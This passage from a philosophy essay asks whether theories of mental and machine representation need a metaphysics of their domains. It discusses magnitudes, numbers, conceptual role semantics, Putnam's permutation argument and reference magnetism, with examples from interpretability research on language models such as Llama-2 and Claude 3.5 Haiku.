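Numbers need a different treatment because they don't cause anything. According to *The Primacy of Metaphysics*, the condition under which a number applies makes it the number it is. The number 1 is the number n such that for there to be exactly n apples on the table is for there to be an apple there and no other. For 2, there has to be an apple, a different apple, and no others. The same goes for anything else we can count.

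Peacocke holds that to think of a number as 1 is to have tacit knowledge of this condition. So he explains thoughts about lengths partly by what lengths cause, and thoughts about numbers by what thinkers know about how many things there are. His general argument depends on this sort of variation between domains. The account also makes it unsurprising that numbers are useful for describing the physical world, although it leaves open Linnebo's question about how we come to think of a number as an object.

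### Lee's case against magnitude realism

In *Against Magnitude Realism*, Geoffrey Lee (2023) accepts that tables have lengths and gases have temperatures, but rejects the idea that these everyday magnitudes are something over and above the facts of basic physics. He calls a magnitude "lightweight" if a being who knew all those facts could define it from them, and "heavyweight" if not. On a lightweight view, the temperature of a gas is just how energetically its molecules move on average, whereas on a heavyweight view it is a further fact that their motion gives rise to through something like a law of nature.

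Peacocke distinguishes real magnitudes from quantities that someone merely defines. For example, we could add up the heights of the highest mountain in each country on a continent and divide by the number of cars there, but the result would explain nothing. Lee agrees that temperature explains things and this number doesn't, but he sees no reason to think that only heavyweight magnitudes can explain things. If we learned that temperature was lightweight, we would still say that the butter melted because the room was warm.

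He also argues that heavyweight magnitudes introduce differences that don't seem real. If temperature is separate from molecular motion, some law has to connect them. A law could relate their ratios, so that doubling the average energy doubles the temperature, but it wouldn't determine which temperature goes with which energy. We would need an extra constant to settle that, and we could then conceive of a world in which every temperature was twice as high while every molecule moved just as it does here. The difference between that world and ours seems to be only a change of units.

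Relativity raises a second problem for heavyweight magnitudes. The time between two events depends on the frame of reference, and anyone who knows the durations and distances in one frame can calculate them in another. If the magnitudes in every frame are heavyweight, there are a huge number of extra facts, and it is puzzling that we can work out one set from another by pure calculation. If only one frame has heavyweight magnitudes, that frame is special, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. Lee concludes that no frame has them. Peacocke already says that an object has a magnitude only relative to a frame, but Lee points out that this doesn't explain why the calculation works.

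These are good objections to heavyweight magnitudes, but it's less clear that Peacocke needs magnitudes to be heavyweight. He doesn't explain how temperatures depend on molecules, so Lee borrows an account from another philosopher, Jonathan Schaffer, and admits that his target is a hybrid that Peacocke and Schaffer might both reject. On Lee's own view, magnitudes are as easy to introduce as definitions, so there are vast numbers of strange ones, and some of them might be related to each other in the same patterns as ordinary causes and effects. Lee hopes to show that these are not genuine causes, but he regards this problem as the strongest argument for the opposing view.

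Peacocke's Primary Thesis would survive if Lee were right, because it doesn't depend on which theory of magnitudes is true. If the true theory of temperature defines it in terms of molecules, an account of how we represent temperature can cite that definition. Lee says that how far away someone represents an object as being can explain why they reach for it, whether or not distance is heavyweight. Peacocke's explanation of why we don't see in centimetres would also survive, because a lightweight length need not involve a unit either.

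Two of Lee's further suggestions would raise more serious problems for Peacocke. The first is that for an object to weigh five kilograms may be for it to have a certain place in an abstract mathematical model that we apply to the relations between objects. Lee thinks we may be free to choose how to extend such a model to merely possible objects. If so, an account of what five kilograms is would have to mention our way of representing it, and Peacocke would have to give up a metaphysics-first view of mass for a no-priority view. The second is that perception may simplify the world so heavily that an experience has no single fixed content. Colour vision, for example, reduces the endless ways surfaces can reflect light to a few dimensions. But Lee only sketches this idea, and someone could accept lightweight magnitudes without it.

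### Places, dates and sums in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, an early study of magnitudes in language models, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and works of art through Llama-2, a family of models now several generations old. They trained linear probes on the activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or each person's or work's date.

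They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. The probes scored 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. More flexible probes did hardly any better.

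Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score well even if the model recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn the latitude and longitude of the middle of each country and put every French town in the middle of France, in which case the map would come from the probe and not from the model. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The average error for places in those countries rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put an omitted country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, which the probe learns to translate into ours.

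If that is correct, it fits Peacocke's view of units. Latitude and longitude are our way of specifying places, and a model could represent how places are laid out without using them. But the study did not rule out a finer set of yes-or-no categories that don't follow national borders.

The probes also didn't show that the model used the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron's activation at various values while the smallest Llama-2 model completed sentences about when a work was written. This changed the decade the model predicted. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) looked for a curve in the same model's activation space that corresponded to release dates from 1950 to 2020, and found one that roughly separated the decades. Pushing the activations along this curve influenced the years the model gave for famous songs, films and books.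 This makes "release date" a better label for the curve than something that merely changes over time, such as musical style.

Representations of numbers in arithmetic have a different shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings, including those of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), that language models arrange numbers in a helix and use it for addition. A helix is like a spiral staircase. If each turn has ten steps, numbers with the same last digit are directly above one another, and adding rotations gives the last digit of a sum. Seven steps and then five more make one full turn and two steps, so 7 + 5 ends in 2. The height distinguishes 12 from 2 and 22.

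A structure for addition does not by itself fix which numbers a model represents. If we doubled every number, each correct sum would still be correct. For example, 7 + 5 = 12 would become 14 + 10 = 24. A network that could only add might therefore be using "7" for seven or for fourteen. Multiplication would remove this ambiguity, since doubling turns 2 × 3 = 6 into 4 × 6 = 12, which is false. Peacocke's account also removes it, by requiring that "7" be connected to there being seven things. To check whether a model meets his condition, researchers would have to look at how it counts as well as how it adds.

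### A curve for counting characters

In work Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one test, the earlier lines implied a limit of 50 characters, and the last line so far was "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters including spaces. Adding "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line. When the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, and the model writes it on the same line.

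This is harder than it looks because the model receives a list of tokens without their character counts. Gurnee and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. But the model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Ten of the units in a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder each responded to one stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters. The stretches were longer at higher counts, much as people and animals distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones.

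The curve also affects what the model does. Deleting the dimensions it occupies greatly harmed the model's predictions only when the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the activations at the end of the "aluminum" line with those typical of another count changed whether the model started a new line.

Let p(n) be the point on this curve for n characters. For the curve to represent a count, the points must first be in the right order, so that moving one way along the curve corresponds to more characters. They are, but we have to follow the curve to see it, because the curve ripples and the activations for one count can be more similar to those for a distant count than to those for a closer one.

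A count requires addition as well as order. The letters of the alphabet are ordered, but Z is not 26 times A. We can define p(20) ⊕ p(20) as the point the model should reach if it reads 20 characters and then 20 more, which is p(40). Then p(40) is twice p(20) on every scale that the representation theorem allows. This ratio comes from the addition and not from distances along the curve, so it holds whether or not p(20) is as far from p(40) as p(40) is from p(60).

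The real curve fits this description only approximately. Probes for the exact count had a typical error of about five characters. The researchers also studied only counts up to 150, but under Suppes's axioms, any two magnitudes have a sum.

Other quantities could have the same structure. If every token had exactly four characters, the points for 20, 40 and 60 characters would also be the points for 5, 10 and 15 tokens, with the same order, sums and ratios. Since a language model writes one token at a time, they would also be the points for 5, 10 and 15 steps of writing. Choosing a unit is harmless when we measure lengths, because metres and feet measure the same lengths. But counting in ones and counting in fours may mean counting different things, so treating the difference as a choice of unit hides the question of which quantity the points represent.

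We can separate these candidates because real tokens vary in length. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model starts with an estimate based on the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and then corrects it for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. A count of tokens or steps would not need that correction. "Character count" is therefore the better label, but we reached it by asking what the curve responds to, not by examining its structure.

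The width of the line on the page is harder to exclude, because in a typewriter font it is exactly proportional to the number of characters. Peacocke's reply to Thompson and Chalmers does not help here, because doubling the size of the print would not interfere with the model, which would receive the same tokens. The best reason for preferring the count is that the size of the print makes no difference to where the lines break, but that is a fact about how the text was produced, not about anything inside the model.

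The model can also appear to make a mistake. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. In listings of changes to a file, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count, and some of the components that normally look back to the last line break also looked back to the "@@". We could say that the model miscounted the characters since the line break, or that it was partly counting characters since the last marker of either kind. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and knowing the structure of counts doesn't solve it.

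### Does the label require real magnitudes?

The mathematics of measurement is enough to show that p(40) is twice p(20). The theorem applies to anything that satisfies the axioms, whether or not magnitudes exist in addition to the things that have them. Because it is so general, it can't establish that the curve represents characters. Peacocke makes a similar point about geometry, where the same axioms hold in a space and in another with every distance doubled. He concludes that there is more to a magnitude than the axioms it satisfies.

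The mathematics here doesn't explain what makes two lines equal in character count. They are equal if we can pair off their characters with none left over. That explanation counts as metaphysics in Peacocke's sense, but it is very modest. We can accept it without believing that the count is something over and above the characters, so the label requires only a lightweight view like Lee's.

The researchers also didn't need a complete account of what counts as a character before they could apply the label "character count". For example, a computer can store "é" as one code or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the label doesn't specify which to use, but this hardly matters in ordinary English text. Telling similar quantities apart did matter. Gurnee and colleagues say that their first attempts went badly partly because they didn't know to distinguish the current character count from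 the line width. They found the right quantities only after an automatic search for units had given them clues. So the case counts against a strong version of the knowledge claim, but it also shows that a poor grasp of the domain can lead interpreters to look for the wrong thing.

The explanation claim does better. Someone who wants a single theory of content for every domain could say that a state represents whichever quantity causes it and has an order and sums that match the state's. This theory mentions order and addition, though not characters, and Peacocke holds that order and addition are what make something an extensive magnitude. He could fairly say that the theory already contains a general metaphysics of magnitudes, and that it wouldn't help explain how anything represents the Golden Gate Bridge, which we can't add to anything.

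## The view that functional role or structure fixes content

The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide when to start a new line is labeled "character count" largely because of that role. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a role of this kind is enough to give any state its content. If they are right, we can explain what makes a state represent the Golden Gate Bridge by describing how it interacts with other states, without an account of what bridges are.

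### Roles in reasoning

Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, reasoning and decision-making. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers traces such approaches to Rudolf Carnap's work in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars's in the 1950s.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives the example of a symbol "→" in a thinker's internal code. Suppose the thinker has stored "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". If storing "Felix is a cat" tends to make her store "Felix is an animal", and storing "Felix is not an animal" tends to make her store "Felix is not a cat", then "→" behaves as "if … then" should. On Block's view, this makes it mean "if … then". A word's conceptual role doesn't include causes and effects that have nothing to do with reasoning, such as newspaper ink rubbing off on fish wrapped in the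 paper.

Scientific terms are a good case for the theory. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, points out that nobody learns "force", "mass" and "momentum" from definitions that avoid the other terms of Newtonian mechanics, because none exist. Students learn the terms together, by solving problems with them. Similarly, a modern chemist who wants to understand the phlogiston theory has to learn how eighteenth-century chemists used its terms, including "phlogiston", which had a role even though it referred to nothing.

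Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, extend the point to ordinary things like postage stamps. There could be stamps of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, or pheromone stamps for intelligent ants. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference can't determine the concept. They think the concept depends roughly on the fact that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A defender of reference can answer that "stamp" stands for a property, which glass stamps would also have. But something must connect the word to that property, and the word's links with letters and payment are a natural candidate.

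Piantadosi and Hill were replying to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns to predict the messages, and eventually intercepts them and answers one of the islanders convincingly. But it couldn't pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what "coconut" means, and that language models trained only on text are in the same position. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers thought that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

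Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept, such as what coconuts look like, but argue that it has other parts, which people also rely on. Text is a good guide to these parts because human conceptual roles produced it, just as the moon's movements are a guide to the gravity that causes them. As evidence, they cite work in which researchers aligned word representations learned from different languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words matched. They also hold that we can't work out what a model's states mean from its architecture, training data and objective, only from the relations between the states. If they are right, we have to examine the model's internal states to learn what they mean.

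### Which roles count?

Brandom's inferentialism places the roles that fix content in a community's practice. He contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. Both respond to the same objects, but only the person treats "it's red" as a reason to say "it's coloured" and a reason against saying "it's green". For Brandom, these connections give the report its content. But he also counts the circumstances in which people make observations, and the actions their claims lead to, as part of a claim's role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise says that inferentialism in general needs some interaction with the world to connect "this is a cat" with cats.

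Any version of the theory has to say which parts of a word's role matter. Block imagines two people, only one of whom is ready to infer "dangerous" from "tiger". If every inference counts, they mean different things by "tiger", and so do any two language models that differ in what they say about tigers. Horwich's answer, in his use theory, is to count only the basic regularities in how people use a word, the ones that explain the rest of its use. Block is willing to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

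Mistakes cause more trouble. If someone regularly takes coyotes for dogs, this is part of how she uses "dog". If we count it as part of the meaning, she is right about the coyotes, which is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Block mentions the suggestion that we idealise the errors away, as physicists ignore friction in the laws of falling bodies. Physicists can do this because they know what friction is, but to know what to ignore in her use of "dog", we already need some way to tell dogs from coyotes.

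Conceptual roles and metaphysics need not be rivals. Block lists Peacocke among the proponents of conceptual role theory because of his 1992 work on the inferences that people find immediately compelling. Peacocke objects only to versions of the theory that leave out reference, as he does with use theories.

### Matching structures

On a structural theory, a set of states represents a domain because relations between the states mirror relations between things in the domain. A relation R between states mirrors a relation S between things if some pairing f assigns a thing to each state so that R holds between states v and w exactly when S holds between f(v) and f(w). R and S need not be alike. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so activity at the same time mirrors closeness in space.

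Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models, including Gurnee and Tegmark's maps and timelines in Llama-2. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words like "violet" and "turquoise" with a standard three-dimensional scheme for the colours themselves. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models had learned only from text.

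Williams argues that a match like this is not enough, because matches are too easy to find. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he adds two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity**: the system's processing must respond to the internal relation. The neurons in a brain might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might match something outside, but nothing in the brain reacts to the shades.
- **Success relevance**: the match must help to explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't help the frog.

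There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when models named Poland's capital, certain layers added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to activations that favoured "China" gave "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and Williams treats the result as suggestive.

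Success relevance is harder to show. Patterns in how people use colour words may resemble the similarities between colours, so a model could be exploiting those patterns and match the colours only as a side effect. What counts as success also depends on the model's task. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people will write. Williams argues that training settles which task a model has. Training to predict text rewards probable words, while later training on human ratings can reward true answers.

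Even a model trained only on prediction might use real geography to make its predictions. Williams proposes a test in which researchers adjust the activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that occur together most often in text, and see which helps the model more. The two can differ, since people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023. When they pushed activations away from the right latitude and longitude, two models became clearly worse at identifying which country a city was in. However, they scored answers for truth, whereas the models' training had rewarded only prediction, and they didn't test whether word patterns could explain the result.

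### The permutation argument

Putnam, who devised Twin Earth, also devised an argument that threatens every theory on which internal relations fix reference. An interpretation I of a language gives each name a an object I(a) from some domain. It also gives each relation word R a set of ordered pairs, I(R), containing the pairs of objects that stand in the relation. A permutation π reshuffles the domain, sending each object to exactly one object and leaving none out. We can use it to define a new interpretation J:

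- J(a) = π(I(a)) for every name a
- J(R) = the set of all pairs (π(x), π(y)) such that (x, y) is in I(R)

The sentence "a R b" is true on J exactly when (π(I(a)), π(I(b))) is in J(R). Because π never sends two objects to the same object, this happens exactly when (I(a), I(b)) is in I(R), that is, when "a R b" is true on I. So the simplest sentences have the same truth values on I and J. Sentences built from them with "not", "and" and "or" do too, since their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. The same holds for sentences with "every" and "some", because π covers the whole domain, so an object fits a description on I exactly when its image fits it on J.

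Take a language with three names and the relation "north of". Let π send Oslo to Rome, Rome to Cairo, and Cairo to Oslo.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Cairo |
| "Cairo" | Cairo | Oslo |
| "north of" | (Oslo, Rome), (Oslo, Cairo), (Rome, Cairo) | (Rome, Cairo), (Rome, Oslo), (Cairo, Oslo) |

On the permuted interpretation, "north of" means roughly "north of, except that Oslo counts as furthest south". "Oslo is north of Rome" is then about Rome and Cairo but is still true, and "Cairo is north of Rome" is about Oslo and Cairo but is still false. "Nothing is north of Oslo" means that nothing bears the new relation to Rome, which is also true.

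Suppose that a network has states that work like these sentences. It moves from "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Cairo" to "Oslo is north of Cairo", and this step preserves truth on both interpretations. The permutation changes nothing inside the network, so the internal roles of its states can't make one of them represent Oslo instead of Rome.

The argument has less force when a network represents its own input, because a functional role that starts from the input tokens already connects the network to something definite. That reason does not apply when a text-only model represents cities, because cities are not part of its input.

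### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Putnam's argument rearranges the same cities, but Newman's objection implies that any other objects could take their place, provided there are enough of them.

Suppose we say only that a network's states share their structure with some collection of things, meaning that some relation on the collection matches the relation among the states. For example, let R order three states from first to third. We can pair these states, in order, with a teapot, a shoe and a lamp, and define a relation S that holds from one object to another exactly when R holds from the first object's state to the second's. S then puts the teapot before the shoe and the lamp, and the shoe before the lamp, so the objects have the same structure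 as the states.

This works for any structure and any collection of the right size. We can give any 150 pebbles the structure of Claude's 150 average points for character counts by assigning the pebbles an order and partial sums copied from the curve. So if we learn only that a collection has a certain structure under some relation or other, we learn only how many things are in it.

One can fairly object that we invented the relation between the teapot and the shoe just to get a match. But this objection appeals to more than structure, because requiring a real relation, such as distance or similarity in colour, puts a condition on the domain.

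### Adding a second factor

Block accepts that internal role doesn't settle reference. In his two-factor theory, conceptual role includes only what is inside the body and gives narrow meaning, while a separate factor, perhaps a causal one, connects words to the world. The twins in Putnam's story share the internal factor when they say "water" but differ in the external one. The permuted interpretation of "Oslo" fits the word's internal role, but the external factor can rule it out.

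Gilbert Harman prefers a single factor. His conceptual roles extend beyond the body to things people see and act on, so that the concept of red is partly a matter of perceiving red objects. Block calls these roles "long-armed" and doubts that they are a real alternative. Suppose an astronaut splashes down on Twin Earth and radios home "Surrounded by water". Her perceptions now connect her word to XYZ, but Harman agrees with Putnam that her message is false, so he has to count the stuff she normally refers to instead. Block concludes that Harman has brought a theory of reference into his roles. If we restrict the roles to what happens inside the body, we get the two-factor theory back.

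Both versions imply the dependence claim, because on both of them the same internal workings can carry different contents in different surroundings. Whether they also imply the explanation claim depends on Block's further suggestion that the internal factor determines what kind of external factor a word has. This would answer Peacocke's challenge to explain why different domains need different relations. Perhaps we relate "tree" to trees through perception because of how we use "tree", and "seven" to seven through counting because of how we use "seven", in which case the explanation need not appeal to the nature of trees or numbers.

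This answers only half of the challenge, because no role can guarantee that the relation it requires exists. "Spot", the spaceship passenger's name for a location in absolute space, could have the same role as an ordinary place name. To explain why "Oslo" refers and "Spot" doesn't, we have to mention a difference between cities and points of absolute space.

### Causal constraints

A causal theory of reference rules out the permuted interpretation because the history of the name "Oslo" leads back to Oslo, not Rome. Putnam anticipated this reply. He argued that adding "names refer to what causes their use" to our theory only adds another sentence, and a permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. But the causal theorist proposes that the causal link itself makes the name refer to the city, whether or not our theory says so.

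For language models, the relevant history includes the people who wrote the training text. Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that such a history may be enough for a model's words to refer. Someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic can repeat the claim and say something false about Peano, even if she knows nothing else about him. A model might likewise refer to Peano because it acquired the name from a community that uses it for him.

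Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. As the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out, a person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. They argue that language models have no such intentions. They also object to the proposal that a name in a model refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it. A model has one vector for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share, so the name would refer either to nobody in particular or always to the most famous of them. This objection applies if we consider only the initial vector, but in later layers the activations for the same name vary with the surrounding text and could have different sources.

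Even if causal links fix which cities "Oslo", "Rome" and "Cairo" refer to, those links don't fix what "north of" means. The true sentences about these cities determine which pairs "north of" applies to, but "colder than" and "further from the equator than" apply to the same pairs. Adding Buenos Aires rules out "further from the equator than", because Cairo is north of Buenos Aires but closer to the equator. We chose Buenos Aires by thinking about what it is for one place to be north of another.

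Words for kinds raise a similar issue. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, for Putnam, speakers have to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other people, and that chemistry determines what counts as the same liquid and biology what counts as the same species. So accepting causal constraints clearly means accepting the dependence claim, and for kinds it gives some support to the explanation claim. It doesn't support the knowledge claim, since an interpreter can correctly report that someone is talking about Peano without knowing much about him.

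### Exploiting the match

Williams's conditions handle the teapot and the shoe well, since no system's success depends on the relation we made up for them. They handle permutations less well, because whenever three states match the cities on the usual interpretation, they also match them on the permuted one, and any change to the states damages both matches equally. Williams notes that his test works only when one correspondence can hold without the other, and these two always hold or fail together.

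To exclude the permuted match, we have to say that it doesn't explain success. Suppose a robot uses the three states to plan a drive from Rome to Oslo. It arrives because it headed north, and "north, except that Oslo counts as furthest south" seems to play no part in the explanation. That is plausible, but it relies on a difference in the world between the two relations. The exploitation theorist therefore concedes the dependence claim and comes close to conceding the explanation claim. She can still say "whichever relation explains the success" without describing any particular relation, but she then needs to explain why some relations are explanatory and others aren't. One suggestion is that the explanatory relations are more natural.

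In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects to requiring success at all. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto. Yetman instead requires that information about a thing enable robust behaviour related to that thing. This accounts for the misused map, but it still refers to the domain, because we can't pick out Toronto-related behaviour without mentioning Toronto.

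### Content without reference

The remaining option is to accept the permutation argument and deny that all content involves reference. Piantadosi and Hill come close to this when they treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, important for some concepts but not others. A theorist who fully adopts this option need not concede any of the three claims about metaphysics, since narrow content depends only on what happens inside the system.

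But Piantadosi and Hill also say that the right relationships between concepts let you determine what a word refers to. If they mean relationships inside the system, the permutation argument shows the claim is false. If they include relationships to things people see and handle, the claim may well be true, but then the content is no longer narrow, and a text-only model lacks many of those relationships.

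Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute narrow content even for logical words, which look like the safest case because "and" doesn't refer to anything in the world. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, which is the same pattern as the word "and", but the gate might be part of an electrical panel that represents nothing. The pattern also fits more than one logical word, since the gate computes "and" if 1 stands for "true" but "or" if 1 stands for "false". A role theorist can reply that a thinker treats truth and falsity differently, by asserting and acting on what she accepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models accept or assert anything, but this denial depends on their separate argument about intentions.

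Narrow content can still explain a good deal. If a direction in Claude works much as the words "Golden Gate Bridge" work in human reasoning, knowing this helps predict what Claude will write when a researcher amplifies that direction. But Block observes that only wide content involves truth values. A state with only narrow content can therefore conflict with the system's other states, but it can't be wrong about a bridge.

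## The view that natural properties settle what a state refers to

David Lewis wanted to answer Putnam's permutation argument without giving up reference. Chalmers explains in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* that Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks, and that words tend to refer to the more natural ones. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism because natural properties act as if they attract words.

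### Green and grue

Lewis holds that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and that other properties are more natural the more easily they can be defined in terms of these. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best combines two features: it fits what speakers accept, and it assigns natural things to their words. If two interpretations fit equally well, the more natural one is correct.

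The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about prediction, but it also illustrates Lewis's proposal. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So if "green" had always meant grue, people would have been right about emeralds just as often.

What speakers would do later can't break the tie. Someone who digs up a new green emerald in 2031 will surely call it "green", and if the word means grue, she will be wrong. But people do make mistakes, and we can't tell whether this is one until we know what the word means. Lewis's proposal breaks the tie in favour of green. Green is a long way from fundamental physics, but grue is further, because green things resemble one another in colour, whereas the grue things include green emeralds and blue sapphires.

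The ranking of properties by naturalness has to come from the world and not from our vocabulary, because the length of a definition depends on which words we start with. Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" ("grue" with the colours swapped) would need to mention a date to define "green". The ranking also counts against reading "north of" as "north of, except that Oslo counts as furthest south".

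### How naturalness differs from individuation

Lewis's view implies the dependence claim. According to Chalmers, "gold" refers to the element rather than to a mixed category of gold and fool's gold, partly because the element is more natural. If gold and fool's gold had turned out to share a hidden nature, the word might have referred to both, even if nothing inside the speakers had been different.

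Peacocke's thesis instead concerns what makes a property the one it is, which we can explain as clearly for grue as for green. Grue also passes Peacocke's test for spurious concepts, since people can see green and blue things and read a calendar. People can think about grue, but it is unlikely to be what someone means by "green".

Lewis's rule is also the same for every domain, so he could state it once and leave other people to say what lengths, numbers and cities are. Peacocke needs to rule this out. So reference magnetism supports only a general version of the explanation claim, on which a theory of content has to mention naturalness but need not say what makes the things in each domain what they are. Peacocke could reply that we can't rank a property's naturalness without knowing what the property is. We do need that knowledge to apply the rule, but this doesn't show that the rule is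 incomplete.

Ranking properties by naturalness can also favour the wrong one. Character count was the better label for Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-break curve, but the width of a printed line matches the curve's structure equally well. Width also looks more natural by Lewis's standard, because it is a physical length, while characters depend on human conventions. Lewis could reply that width fits less well, since print size doesn't affect the line breaks, but then the choice would depend on fit alone.

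### Chalmers's objections

Chalmers agrees that naturalness affects what some words refer to, but he thinks this is usually because speakers expect it to. People expect "mass" to refer to something fairly basic, but they expect this less of "weight" and hardly at all of "Canberra". If naturalness affected what all words refer to equally, "weight" would presumably refer to mass. Chalmers suggests that speakers associate a word like "electron" with a description such as "the relatively natural thing that does this". Lewis himself had used similar reasoning to argue that causes matter to reference only because speakers think they do.

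Chalmers then asks whether naturalness can make speakers wrong even when they know all the relevant facts and have thought carefully. If it can, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and almost everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. If it can't, the speakers' judgments already reflect everything naturalness contributes, so it is hard to see why we should give it a separate role.

A defender can answer that naturalness only breaks ties. Putnam's argument suggests that speakers' judgments leave many ties, even after careful thought. Chalmers replies that naturalness would then need to fix the reference of only one word, "natural", and descriptions containing that word could fix the reference of the others. He finds this view elegant but odd. He also argues that something other than naturalness must connect each word with its description, and suggests that inferential role does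 this.

Chalmers does leave room for naturalness to play a smaller role. In an example of Saul Kripke's, "quus" is an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 for larger ones. Someone who says that 65 + 78 = 5 might mean quus and be right, or mean plus and be malfunctioning, and her behaviour could be the same either way. Chalmers allows that she may mean plus because addition is more natural, but he also considers explaining what she means by how she ought to reason.

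Neural networks are more like this speaker than like the careful ones. Suppose a network adds correctly up to twelve digits and then starts to fail. It may represent addition and make mistakes, or it may represent an operation that matches addition only up to twelve digits. The network need not contain anything that corresponds to a description such as "the natural operation that does this", so if naturalness decides between the two, it must do so from outside the network. A defender of the view could therefore accept Chalmers's argument about careful speakers and still apply Lewis's idea to networks. She would then have to explain how natural each operation is, and fundamental physics doesn't obviously rank arithmetical operations by naturalness.

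### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If some properties really are more natural than others, we might expect different learners to find the same ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, which here correspond to training data.

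Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the most similar activations in a language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that match, |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k, over all the items, where A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of k neighbours for item i and k is ten in this test.

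In this test, identical arrangements score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.01. Better language models tended to score higher, but the scores reached only 0.16. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn similarities between observations, where the similarity of a and b is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], apart from a constant. This is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose each event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events produce the same picture or the same caption. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a network trained on pictures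 and one trained on captions learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out a great deal, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

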